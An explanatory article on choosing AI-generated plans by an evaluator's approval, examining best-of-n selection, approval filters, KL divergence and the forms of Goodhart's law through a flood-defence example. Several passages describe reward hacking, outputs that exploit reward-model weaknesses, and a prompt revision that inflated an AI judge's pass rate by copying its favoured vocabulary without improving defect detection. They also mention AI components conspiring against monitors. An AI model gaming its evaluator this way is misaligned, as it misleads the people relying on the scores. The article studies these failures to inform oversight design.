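# Choosing plans by an evaluator's approval, and how Goodhart's law applies

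## What does it mean to select plans by approval?

In selection by approval, one system generates many candidate plans, and another system, human or machine, judges them before anyone has tried them and chooses which to carry out. Architecture competitions and research-grant panels have long worked this way. AI increases the number of candidates. A language model can draft hundreds of plans in the time a planning office takes to draft one, so more of the decision depends on how the evaluator chooses among them.

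Suppose a city on a tidal river wants better flood defences. It writes a brief describing the budget, the shape of the river and the size of storm the defences must withstand. An AI system generates two hundred plans from the brief. Some raise the existing river wall, some put a barrier across the river mouth, and some turn farmland upstream back into floodplain. A panel of engineers, finance officers and residents reads the plans and gives each a mark out of 100. The city then builds one of them, though a storm that would really test it may not come for thirty years.

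The *proposer* is the system that generates the plans. The *evaluator* is the person, model or panel that scores or approves them, and the *approval score* is the evaluator's rating of a plan, available before anyone carries the plan out. *Quality* is how good a plan is by the standard its users care about. For the city, that might be the flood damage the defences prevent over their lifetime, weighed against the money and disruption they require. The city wants quality, but it has only approval scores when it decides. An *overrated plan* is one whose approval score is well above its quality. Evaluators also score some good plans too low, but a city that builds the highest-scoring plan seldom builds an underrated one.

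### The open agency model

The best-known proposal to run advanced AI on this pattern is *The Open Agency Model*, a post from early 2023 by the engineer Eric Drexler. It describes an alternative to what Drexler called the unitary agent, a single AI that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce varied proposals, independent critics help people choose among them, and separate task-oriented systems carry out the chosen plan within set schedules and budgets.

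Drexler bases his case on how language models already behave. They produce different outputs each time they run, and in routine use "most outputs are discarded". A prompt gives them their goal, so changing the goal means writing another prompt, whereas an agent pursuing a goal may defend it against change. If one system writes a plan and another carries it out, the plan must also exist as a description that the second system can follow, and people can usually read that description too.

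Drexler's architecture separates roles, and he warns that this doesn't require weak or narrow components, since a very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. He thinks the arrangement suits work that already needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, much better than it suits driving a car or playing a board game. He also wants plans to proceed in small steps, with revision along the way.

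Drexler has kept to the idea. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), he compares it to how human institutions put spacecraft on the Moon, with planning teams that generate alternatives, decision-makers who choose, and operational units that do bounded jobs. Competing AI models would propose plans, and people advised by other AI systems would choose among them. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic summarised the essay in his newsletter, in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026). He found much of it sensible and concluded that people should build such institutions before very powerful systems arrive.

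In a footnote to the 2023 post, Drexler writes that plans are not patterns of activity inside a neural network, and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This is a sensible safety rule, because a flood plan that nobody on the panel can follow might have serious hidden flaws, and with 199 others to choose from, the city loses little by rejecting it. But the filter acts on a plan's description, since the panel sees only text, drawings, cost tables and a summary of a hydrological model. Rejecting poorly explained plans removes some good ones along with the bad. It keeps bad plans that are well explained, and these then make up a larger share of the plans that remain.

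### Choosing is the harder half

Developers of language models already run a small version of this loop, mostly on questions with checkable answers. As Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes, drawing many candidate solutions and keeping one is now a standard way to raise accuracy. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, another language model acting as judge, or simply a count of how many samples reached the same answer. Iyengar splits the chance of success into two factors:

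P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the evaluator picks it, given that it exists)

Only the first factor grows predictably as the number of candidates rises. On MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, repeated samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a small model that Meta released in 2024) included at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems. The most common answer among the samples was correct for only about 43%. So for more than half of the problems, the proposer produced a correct answer that the evaluator did not select.

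The model is old, and stronger proposers would do better on these problems, but the gap is still worth keeping in mind for the city. Iyengar could measure how often selection failed because mathematics problems have answers that can be looked up. The city has no such answers for its two hundred flood plans and will build only one of them, so if the panel passes over the best plan, the city will probably never find out.

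The evaluator is often a trained model, and the most common kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants. People compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and a second model, the evaluator, learns from their choices to predict which output people would prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

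That second model is the *reward model*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual way to fit one. It gives every output a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two plans have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If plan A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the predictions. A reward model fitted this way can therefore be used to predict which of two flood plans people would prefer, but the comparisons alone don't determine what score makes a plan good enough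 to build.

A reward model's score predicts which plan people would prefer, so it can be wrong about quality either because the model mispredicts people or because people prefer the worse plan. Liu and colleagues warn that training a language model against an imperfect reward model can move it towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without being any better. Selection by approval picks among the proposer's outputs without changing the proposer, but like training, it favours whatever scores well.

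### Two selection rules

"Pick by approval" can mean two procedures. Under *best-of-n*, the city draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest approval score. Under an *approval filter*, the evaluator judges candidates pass or fail, and the city can choose any that pass. It might draw lots among the accepted plans, or build the first one to pass. Real procedures often combine the two, for instance by removing every plan over budget and then ranking the rest. However, the two rules respond differently to the same errors.

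An invented example with five of the city's plans makes the difference concrete. The quality column holds numbers that the panel cannot see.

| Plan | Approval score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at the river mouth | 91 | 64 |
| Higher river wall | 74 | 70 |
| New pumping stations | 71 | 60 |
| Restored floodplain upstream | 66 | 78 |
| Moving the most exposed houses | 40 | 35 |

The barrier plan comes with fine drawings and an optimistic assumption about silt that no one on the panel is equipped to question. The floodplain plan is the best of the five, but its report is dull. Best-of-n picks the barrier, which has a quality of 64. An approval filter with a pass mark of 65 accepts the first four plans, whose average quality is 68, so a city that chose among them at random would do slightly better on average. With other errors, best-of-n could just as easily do better. Best-of-n depends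 entirely on whether the panel is right about its top-rated plan. Under the filter, overrating the barrier by 27 points does no more harm than a smaller error that also carried it past the pass mark.

The two rules differ more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the city orders another two hundred plans from the same proposer. Under the filter, the extra candidates make it more likely that at least one plan passes, but the mix of accepted plans stays much the same. Under best-of-n, the winner now has to beat 399 others, so its score tends to be higher than the last winner's, and the city depends on the panel's judgement in a range of marks the panel has seldom used. Iyengar derives this contrast formally for right-or-wrong answers. With many candidates, the filter's success rate approaches the share of correct answers among everything the evaluator accepts, while the success rate of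 best-of-n approaches the share among answers with the very highest scores. Which share is larger depends on the evaluator and has to be measured.

A filter can reject all two hundred plans, and the city then has to loosen the check or ask for more plans. Best-of-n always returns a plan, even if all of them are bad.

### Goodhart's law without a villain

The general worry about choosing by a score is known in economics as *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. People usually illustrate the law with somebody gaming the system, such as a school that drills its pupils for the test. In the city's case, that would be a contractor who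 learns that the panel likes handsome drawings and spends the survey budget on an illustrator.

Much of the argument over Drexler's proposal has been about this sort of bad faith. To address the fear that AI components might conspire, he proposes giving them opposed roles, so that critics and monitors work against the proposers. In the 2026 essay he argues that the structure can produce trustworthy results even when no single component is fully reliable. He grants that engineering and governance work is still needed on problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

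A reader who commented on Drexler's 2023 post raised a different objection, that even if every component is mostly aligned with what people want, the system as a whole can still push against what they want, for example towards plans that win larger budgets. Another reader replied that the pressure favours what people want, because they will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. The first reader answered that deception was beside the point, since the objection assumed that no component was lying and concerned the behaviour of the whole system.

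The reply about catching deceivers is a good one against deceivers, but it has no grip on an honest mistake about silt. And selection can go wrong with nothing worse than honest mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate the ways in which a measure and a goal come apart. One of them does need an adversary, an agent with goals of its own that exploits the measure. Another needs someone to act on the measure directly, as the city would if it noticed that well-explained plans had tended to be better and told the proposer to add more explanation to all of them. The other two arise from selection pressure alone. In one, selection reaches unusual cases where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds, such as a type of barrier that no member of the panel has ever assessed. The other is simpler still, and they hold that no choice of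 measure can avoid it, short of a perfect one. In the terms used here:

approval score = quality + error

Suppose ten of the flood plans are equally good, each with a quality of 70, and the panel's marks are unbiased but can be off by up to ten points in either direction. The plan with the highest mark will be the one the panel overrated most. If its mark is 79, the city will expect a plan worth 79 and get one worth 70, even though nobody padded a report or tried to mislead anyone. The marks of equally good plans differ only by the panel's errors, so choosing the highest mark means choosing the largest error in a plan's favour.

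Real plans differ in quality as well as in how much the panel misjudges them, and a high mark is usually some evidence of a good plan, so the panel is still worth having. But the city needs to know how the balance between quality and error shifts as it asks for more plans. In particular, it needs to know whether selection alone, without any intent to deceive, can favour overrated plans so strongly that a longer list leaves the city with worse defences.

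## How fast does selection strengthen as candidates are added?

When the city doubles its list from two hundred flood plans to four hundred, selection pressure doubles by one common measure and rises from 4.3 to 5.0 by another. If the panel's marks have a standard deviation of ten points (roughly, a typical mark lies ten points from the average), the expected winning mark rises by about two points. Which figure matters depends on whether the city worries about the typical winner or about one rare, badly overrated plan. All three describe only the approval score, so they hold however well the panel judges.

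### Density ratio and KL divergence

The *density ratio* is how many times more likely a plan is after selection than before it. Under best-of-n it is at most n, because a plan can win only if the proposer writes it, and n drafts are at most n times as likely to include it as one draft. With best-of-200, a plan that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single draft has at most a one-in-5,000 chance of winning.

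For other plans the ratio depends on rank. Suppose a plan outscores a fraction u of everything the proposer writes, and no two plans tie. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of that curve gives

density ratio = n × u^(n−1)

For the top plan, u is 1 and the ratio is n. For a median plan (u = 0.5) under best-of-10, the ratio is 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02, so selection makes the plan about fifty times rarer. Under best-of-100, only the top 4.5% of plans become more likely. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper on training models to imitate best-of-n. They point out that the distribution penalises bad outputs more strongly than it rewards excellent ones.

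The *KL divergence* turns these ratios into one number. It is the average, over winning plans, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. Among winners the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is the logarithm of the highest possible ratio. The second, close to 1 for large n, accounts for most winners ranking a little below the very top. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at 100 and 5.9 at 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000, for which the formula gives only 10 nats.

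OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL to measure the amount of optimization, and shows that if the city takes the first plan that falls in some acceptable set, the KL is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability. An approval filter that passes one plan in ten therefore applies 2.3 nats of optimization, however many plans the city orders.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula for KL, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so neither output ever becomes more than twice as likely as it was originally. The true KL therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit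 as n increases.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously and ties never happen. It is nearly exact when the proposer is unlikely to write the same thing twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For a short question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula can give a value that is far too high even at n = 20. It works well for two hundred long flood plans, which will almost never repeat, provided the marks are fine-grained. If a tenth of all plans share the top mark and the city breaks ties at random, the KL can't exceed 2.3 nats.

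### How high the winning score gets

The third measure, the winner's expected mark, is the one the city would notice. It depends on how the marks are distributed, and the usual starting point is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The share of draws more than t standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). The best of n draws should lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds, which gives t ≈ √(2 log n).

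That estimate is too high for realistic lists. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives 3.24. The integral gives 1.54 at n = 10 and 2.51 at n = 100. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) fits the same quantity with (0.2069 × log log n + 0.942)⁴. Because log log n grows extremely slowly, the best of even a hundred million draws is expected to be only about 5.7 standard deviations above the average.

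| Candidates | Highest density ratio | KL (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Chance that a one-in-10,000 plan appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 99.8% |

A theorem connects the KL column with the top scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that if a property of the plans is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a selection procedure with a given KL can raise the property's average by at most σ√(2 × KL). The proof starts from the fact that the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Choosing the t that makes this bound smallest gives σ√(2 × KL).

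For best-of-1,000, the ceiling is 3.44 standard deviations, and the winner's expected score is close to it at 3.24. The same ceiling applies to quality if quality is normally distributed, so even a perfect panel couldn't improve quality by more than 3.44 standard deviations by choosing from a thousand plans.

The results in this section assume that scores follow a bell curve. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the possible gain depends on the tails of the score distribution, meaning how often the proposer produces extreme values. If scores instead followed an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, the best of 1,000 candidates would average 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, about twice the bell-curve figure.

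### Rare plans

The last column of the table grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates, unlike the two before it. If the proposer writes a certain plan with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n drafts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p until that product nears 1. Going from 10 candidates to 100 makes a one-in-10,000 plan about ten times as likely to appear, while the expected top score rises by less than one standard deviation.

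Suppose an error in this rare plan's cost table halves its apparent price, and the panel would rank it above every other plan. Best-of-n then picks it whenever it appears among the candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise says that whether selection finds a scoring exploit depends on how likely the proposer is to generate it and on the number of draws.

KL barely reflects how much selection raises the probability of a rare plan. Under best-of-100, the faulty plan wins 1% of the time, at a density ratio of nearly 100, but contributes only about 0.05 of the 3.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues have a starker example with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL is about 1.4 nats at both n = 20 and n = 100, while the chance of returning the top output grows fivefold,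 from 0.2% to 1%. At n = 1,000, that chance is nearly 10%, but the KL is only about 1.8 nats.

A city that tracks only its average winning mark could therefore conclude that longer lists make little difference, even though they increase its exposure to one particular mistake tenfold.

### Choosing a plan part by part

Suppose that instead of comparing whole plans, the panel picks the best of eight drafts for each of five independent parts, such as the barrier, pumps, upstream land, evacuation routes and financing. The proposer writes only forty drafts in total. Density ratios of independent parts multiply, so their logarithms add. Each choice contributes log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2 nats, and the five add up to 6.0 nats, as much as picking the best of 1,100 whole plans.

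The highest density ratio is now 8⁵, or 32,768, for a plan in which every part is the one the panel likes best. Best-of-1,100 on whole plans could favour a plan by a factor of at most 1,100. The two measures diverge because forty drafts can combine into 32,768 different plans, and choosing part by part finds the top-scoring combination if the marks add up. But those combinations share parts, so they vary less than 32,768 separately written plans would. A table from the University of Washington gives the expected best of eight normal draws as 1.42 standard deviations above average. With five equally important parts, the whole plan's expected score is therefore 3.2 standard deviations above average, about what the city would get by comparing 800 complete plans.

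Language models can already select this way. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the evaluator keeps one, and the model continues from it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total KL is at most the ordinary formula's value multiplied by the number of blocks, even when later blocks depend on earlier ones. They also report that the method generally gets similar results with about a tenth of the candidates. Drexler's advice to plan in small steps has a drawback here, because every step adds another choice by approval, and selection pressure accumulates even if each list is short.

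### Revision and retraining

Selection accumulates over repeated revisions in much the same way. The city takes the winning plan, asks for eight revised versions, picks the best and starts again. Compared with picking a version at random each time, each round adds at most 1.2 nats. Ten rounds could therefore add up to 12 nats, more than choosing once from 60,000 plans.

Selection strengthens even faster when the proposer is trained on winning plans, because every later list starts from the improved proposer. Sessa and colleagues note that if a proposer already matches best-of-n from the original, then taking the best of n of its plans is equivalent to best-of-n² from the original. Similarly, the best of eight group winners, each the best of its own eight, is the best of all 64. After M rounds the proposer matches best-of-n^M, so ten rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Sessa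 and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models by repeating small steps of this kind, so that a single draft could match the best of many.

| Procedure | Highest density ratio | KL (nats) | Expected score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 40 whole plans | 40 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Five independent parts, best of 8 for each | 32,768 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Five rounds of best-of-8, retraining after each | 32,768 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

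The last row assumes that training copies the winners' distribution perfectly, which no real training run does. If it did, and the plan with the faulty cost table stayed at the top of the panel's ranking, four rounds would raise that plan's share of drafts from one in 10,000 to about one in three.

This kind of training can happen without anyone intending it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, which developers can then use for training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that people choose inconsistently, picking each candidate with probability proportional to e raised to its score. When people choose from many candidates,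 each round multiplies the odds of one output over another by e for every point of difference in score. After ten rounds, a one-point lead has multiplied those odds by about 22,000.

Ferbach and colleagues show that, in this limit, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. The average score rises towards the highest the original proposer could reach, and the variation in scores disappears. Mixing original data into each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original model. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) finds that alternating between two sufficiently different scoring rules also prevents collapse onto one kind of output. Selection still concentrates the model on outputs that either rule scores highly, so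 alternating preserves variety without making either rule more accurate.

Selection can also have lasting effects through instructions, because a prompt affects every later output, while an overrated plan chosen in a one-off competition affects one decision. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

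### Why KL is a poor yardstick across methods

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence, measured in nats, to compare how much different methods optimize. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, since each step started from the model that the last one had changed.

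One problem is that KL counts every change in the proposer's output, including changes that don't affect the evaluator's marks. If training left a proposer writing all its plans in a format it used to choose once in a thousand times, the KL would be 6.9 nats, more than for best-of-1,000, and the marks might not move at all. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can matter while adding little KL. Raising the plan with the faulty cost table from one draft in 10,000 to one in 100 adds less than 0.04 nats.

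KL is more useful for comparing procedures that only reweight the same drafts by the same score, though even these differ somewhat. At 1.4 nats, best-of-10 outscores a random draft 91% of the time, while a filter with the same KL, which passes roughly the top quarter of plans, does so 88% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that the evaluator's own score was a better measure for comparing selection with training. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against the score each had reached than when plotted against KL.

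## When does harder selection only disappoint, and when does it do harm?

Suppose the panel is fair, in that each mark equals the plan's quality plus an error that averages zero and doesn't depend on that quality. Quality and marks are measured relative to the proposer's average plan, and quality and error each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A longer list then gives the city a better plan on average, but one that falls further short of its mark.

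The winner's expected quality is half its score. If a plan scores 3, its quality and its error add up to 3. The two are independent and have the same distribution, so each has an expected value of 1.5. The scores have a variance of 2, so the expected winning score is √2 times the expected highest of n standard normal draws.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality with a perfect panel |
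|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

If marks average 60 with a standard deviation of ten, the best of a hundred plans gets a mark of about 85 and is worth about 72.5. That is 12.5 points less than its mark led the city to expect, but still 12.5 points more than the city could expect from a plan picked at random.

With other variances, the share of the score that survives is the *reliability*, the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores:

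expected quality = average + reliability × (score − average)

Gao and colleagues derive this formula for reward models and point out that it implies quality can only rise with the score. In their measurements, quality rose and later fell, so that pattern must have another cause.

Marks become less informative near the top. In the example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all drafts but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that, with normally distributed errors, this correlation shrinks to zero as selection gets harder while expected quality keeps growing. They call this pattern benign. A city that compared only its ten highest-scoring plans might conclude that the marks were worthless, even though it had used them to find those ten.

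### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit, but it shrinks slowly. When neighbouring options lie one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the disappointment is still 0.54. That figure comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper, which had originally given 0.22 because of a simulation error.

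Auctions have a closely related problem, the *winner's curse*. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil lease, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats this as the same selection rule as best-of-n, with many evaluators judging one item instead of one evaluator judging many. He adds that precision makes a bidder less likely to win. Among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

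In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. With a test of 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every score towards the average before comparing them, as the reliability formula does. If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the city builds the same plan but has a realistic expectation of how good it will be.

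The choice can change when some scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose the panel gives a novel barrier 85 and a familiar type of river wall 80, and the average score is 60. If the barrier's score has a reliability of 0.5 and the wall's has 0.8, shrinking each score toward the average gives 72.5 for the barrier and 76 for the wall, so the city should build the wall.

Shrinking can also change whether the city should build anything. Suppose the average draft would leave the city five points worse off than keeping its present defences. With a reliability of 0.5, a plan must score more than five points above the present defences for the city to expect any gain. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of their models' proposed rewrites were improvements. They show that if every proposal is slightly harmful, a rule that keeps whatever tests better will make performance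 drift downwards, even though each accepted change looks like an improvement. So even unbiased errors can make selection worse than changing nothing.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes ordinary noise as the easiest version of Goodhart's law to beat, since you can "just use Bayes". That works in principle, but the city would need to know how much quality varies among its drafts, and it can't observe quality. Even with plentiful data from Meta's online experiments, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed starting distribution. Hu and Tang found that shrinkage brought the winners' average measured advantage to within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with 5.0 points before, but none of the acceptance rules they tried,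 including one based on shrinkage, beat keeping the best-scoring rewrite over whole runs.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large, and the results so far rely on that. But a misplaced decimal point in a damage estimate can produce an error far larger than a normal distribution would predict. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

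Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with errors like these the gain from selection can vanish. As the pass mark rises without limit, the expected quality of the accepted plans returns to the proposer's average. The theorem needs these conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and average quality is finite.
- Error is *subexponential*. For very large x, two independent errors add up to more than x about twice as often as a single error exceeds x, which means that a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
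- Quality has a much thinner tail than error. For some p above 1, the chance that quality exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, becomes negligible next to the chance that error exceeds t.

If errors are standard normal and the pass mark is 5, an average plan passes only with an error above 5, while a plan two units better passes with an error above 3. The better plan is therefore about 4,700 times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the better plan is about twice as likely to pass at a mark of 10, but only 6% more likely at a mark of 100, so passing at that mark is hardly any evidence of quality.

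*Whether or Where? (2026)* gives the corresponding rate for best-of-n. If the errors have a 1/x³ tail, then once the gain has begun to decline, using eight times as many candidates roughly halves the remaining gain. With a heavier 1/x² tail, four times as many candidates have the same effect. With normally distributed errors, extra candidates keep helping, but each further improvement takes far more of them than the last.

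In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how the quality of the chosen plans changes as selection gets harder, when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality rises and then levels off if the evaluator's errors follow an exponential distribution, but if they follow a power law, such as 1/x³, it rises and then drops sharply back to the average. For the heavy-tailed case, they suggest a rule of thumb that an evaluator whose scores correlate with quality at 0.99 can safely select the top 14% of plans but no smaller share, which is roughly like choosing the best of seven. This rule would be far too cautious for normal errors, so a city would need to know the shape of its panel's errors before adopting it.

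Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a small Llama model. The scores looked roughly normal, which is some evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, at least in these older models. But 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about errors that occur once in a million texts. Kwa and colleagues suspect that when quality falls in practice, it is usually because errors depend on quality.

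### When the top-rated plans are worse than average

Independent error can waste the panel's time, but it can't make best-of-n worse than picking a draft at random. For any given error, a better plan gets a higher score and is more likely to win, so averaged over all errors, selection still favours good plans, if only slightly. The winner can be worse than a random draft only if expected quality falls as scores rise, and falls far enough that the top-rated plans are below average.

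That can happen without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can win despite a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough.

Suppose half the city's drafts are sound and half have a serious flaw. The panel's scores for sound plans average 70, with a standard deviation of 5. Its scores for flawed plans average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, because the panel catches some flaws and is fooled by others. The scores are useful over most of the range, but flawed and sound plans are equally common among those that score above 80, and above 90 the flawed ones outnumber the sound ones by about 43 to 1. As the panel scores more drafts, the winning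 score tends to rise into this range.

Harder selection can stop helping the city even if the panel is unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the panel marks very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large errors, averaging zero, about plans within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these middling plans. They say that the quality of the chosen plan approaches the average as selection gets harder, but it actually approaches one standard deviation above the average, because the better middling plans need a smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, the city stops gaining, although a perfect panel would keep finding better plans.

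El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. Errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. The expected quality of the chosen plan then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A city that checked only the mean and variance of the panel's errors would not detect the problem.

If quality and error are jointly normal, by contrast, expected quality is a straight line in the score even when the two are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula makes the slope

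(variance of quality + covariance) / variance of score

The slope is negative only if errors fall faster than quality rises, and in that case choosing the highest mark lowers expected quality even with just two candidates. So expected quality can rise and then fall as candidates are added only if the distribution is not jointly normal.

The simplest such departure is one rare, harmful plan, such as a barrier that looks excellent on paper but would trap river water behind the city in a storm. Suppose it turns up once in 1,000 drafts and, like the plan with the faulty cost table, always gets the highest score. The probability that it wins among n drafts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. All other plans follow the fair-panel model from the start of this section. The table gives the winner's expected quality if the rare plan is ten standard deviations below average and if it is only average.

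| Candidates | Chance of picking the rare plan | Expected quality if it is harmful | Expected quality if it is average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.5 | 0.84 |

Choosing from ten candidates is much better than taking just one here, but choosing from a thousand is disastrous. The best number of candidates depends on how bad the rare plan is. Going from 10 to 100 raises expected quality only if the rare plan is less than about six standard deviations below average. Going from 100 to 1,000 lowers expected quality even if the rare plan is merely average, because it is then chosen over good plans most of the time.

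Testing the panel beforehand offers little protection. If engineers thoroughly checked a hundred random drafts, nine times out of ten they would not come across the harmful plan, and the panel's marks would look sensible.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* gives a similar example in which 60% of the score reflects real quality and 40% is irrelevant. Score and quality are positively correlated across ordinary drafts, but the worst of three possible outputs narrowly gets the top score. That output appears in 2% of drafts, so best-of-10 would return it 18% of the time and best-of-100 would return it 87% of the time.

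### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant name four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and each calls for different precautions.

In the *regressional* form, choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error, as with the fair panel's winner, which was marked 85 but worth 72.5. When the errors are normal and independent, this form causes only disappointment.

The *extremal* form concerns plans unlike those the panel is used to. The panel may have learned from walls up to four metres high that each extra metre prevents more damage. The top-rated plan has a nine-metre wall, and its weight makes the riverbank slide. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an oversimplified rule like this from a change of regime, where the rule was right for ordinary cases but different forces dominate beyond some point. River gauges that stop registering above five metres would cause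 the second problem, because they would record every larger flood as five metres.

Gao and colleagues think the extremal form of Goodhart's law was the main cause of the drops in quality they measured. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a content recommender, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 random settings, but it underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape what users ask for. The setting with the highest measured value scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions (2026)* gives a mathematical example of a model that is almost perfectly accurate on past data and predicts a large gain from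 the option it rates best, although the real gain is zero. Checking the model on a separate sample of past data doesn't expose the mistake, because that sample contains hardly any cases like the chosen option.

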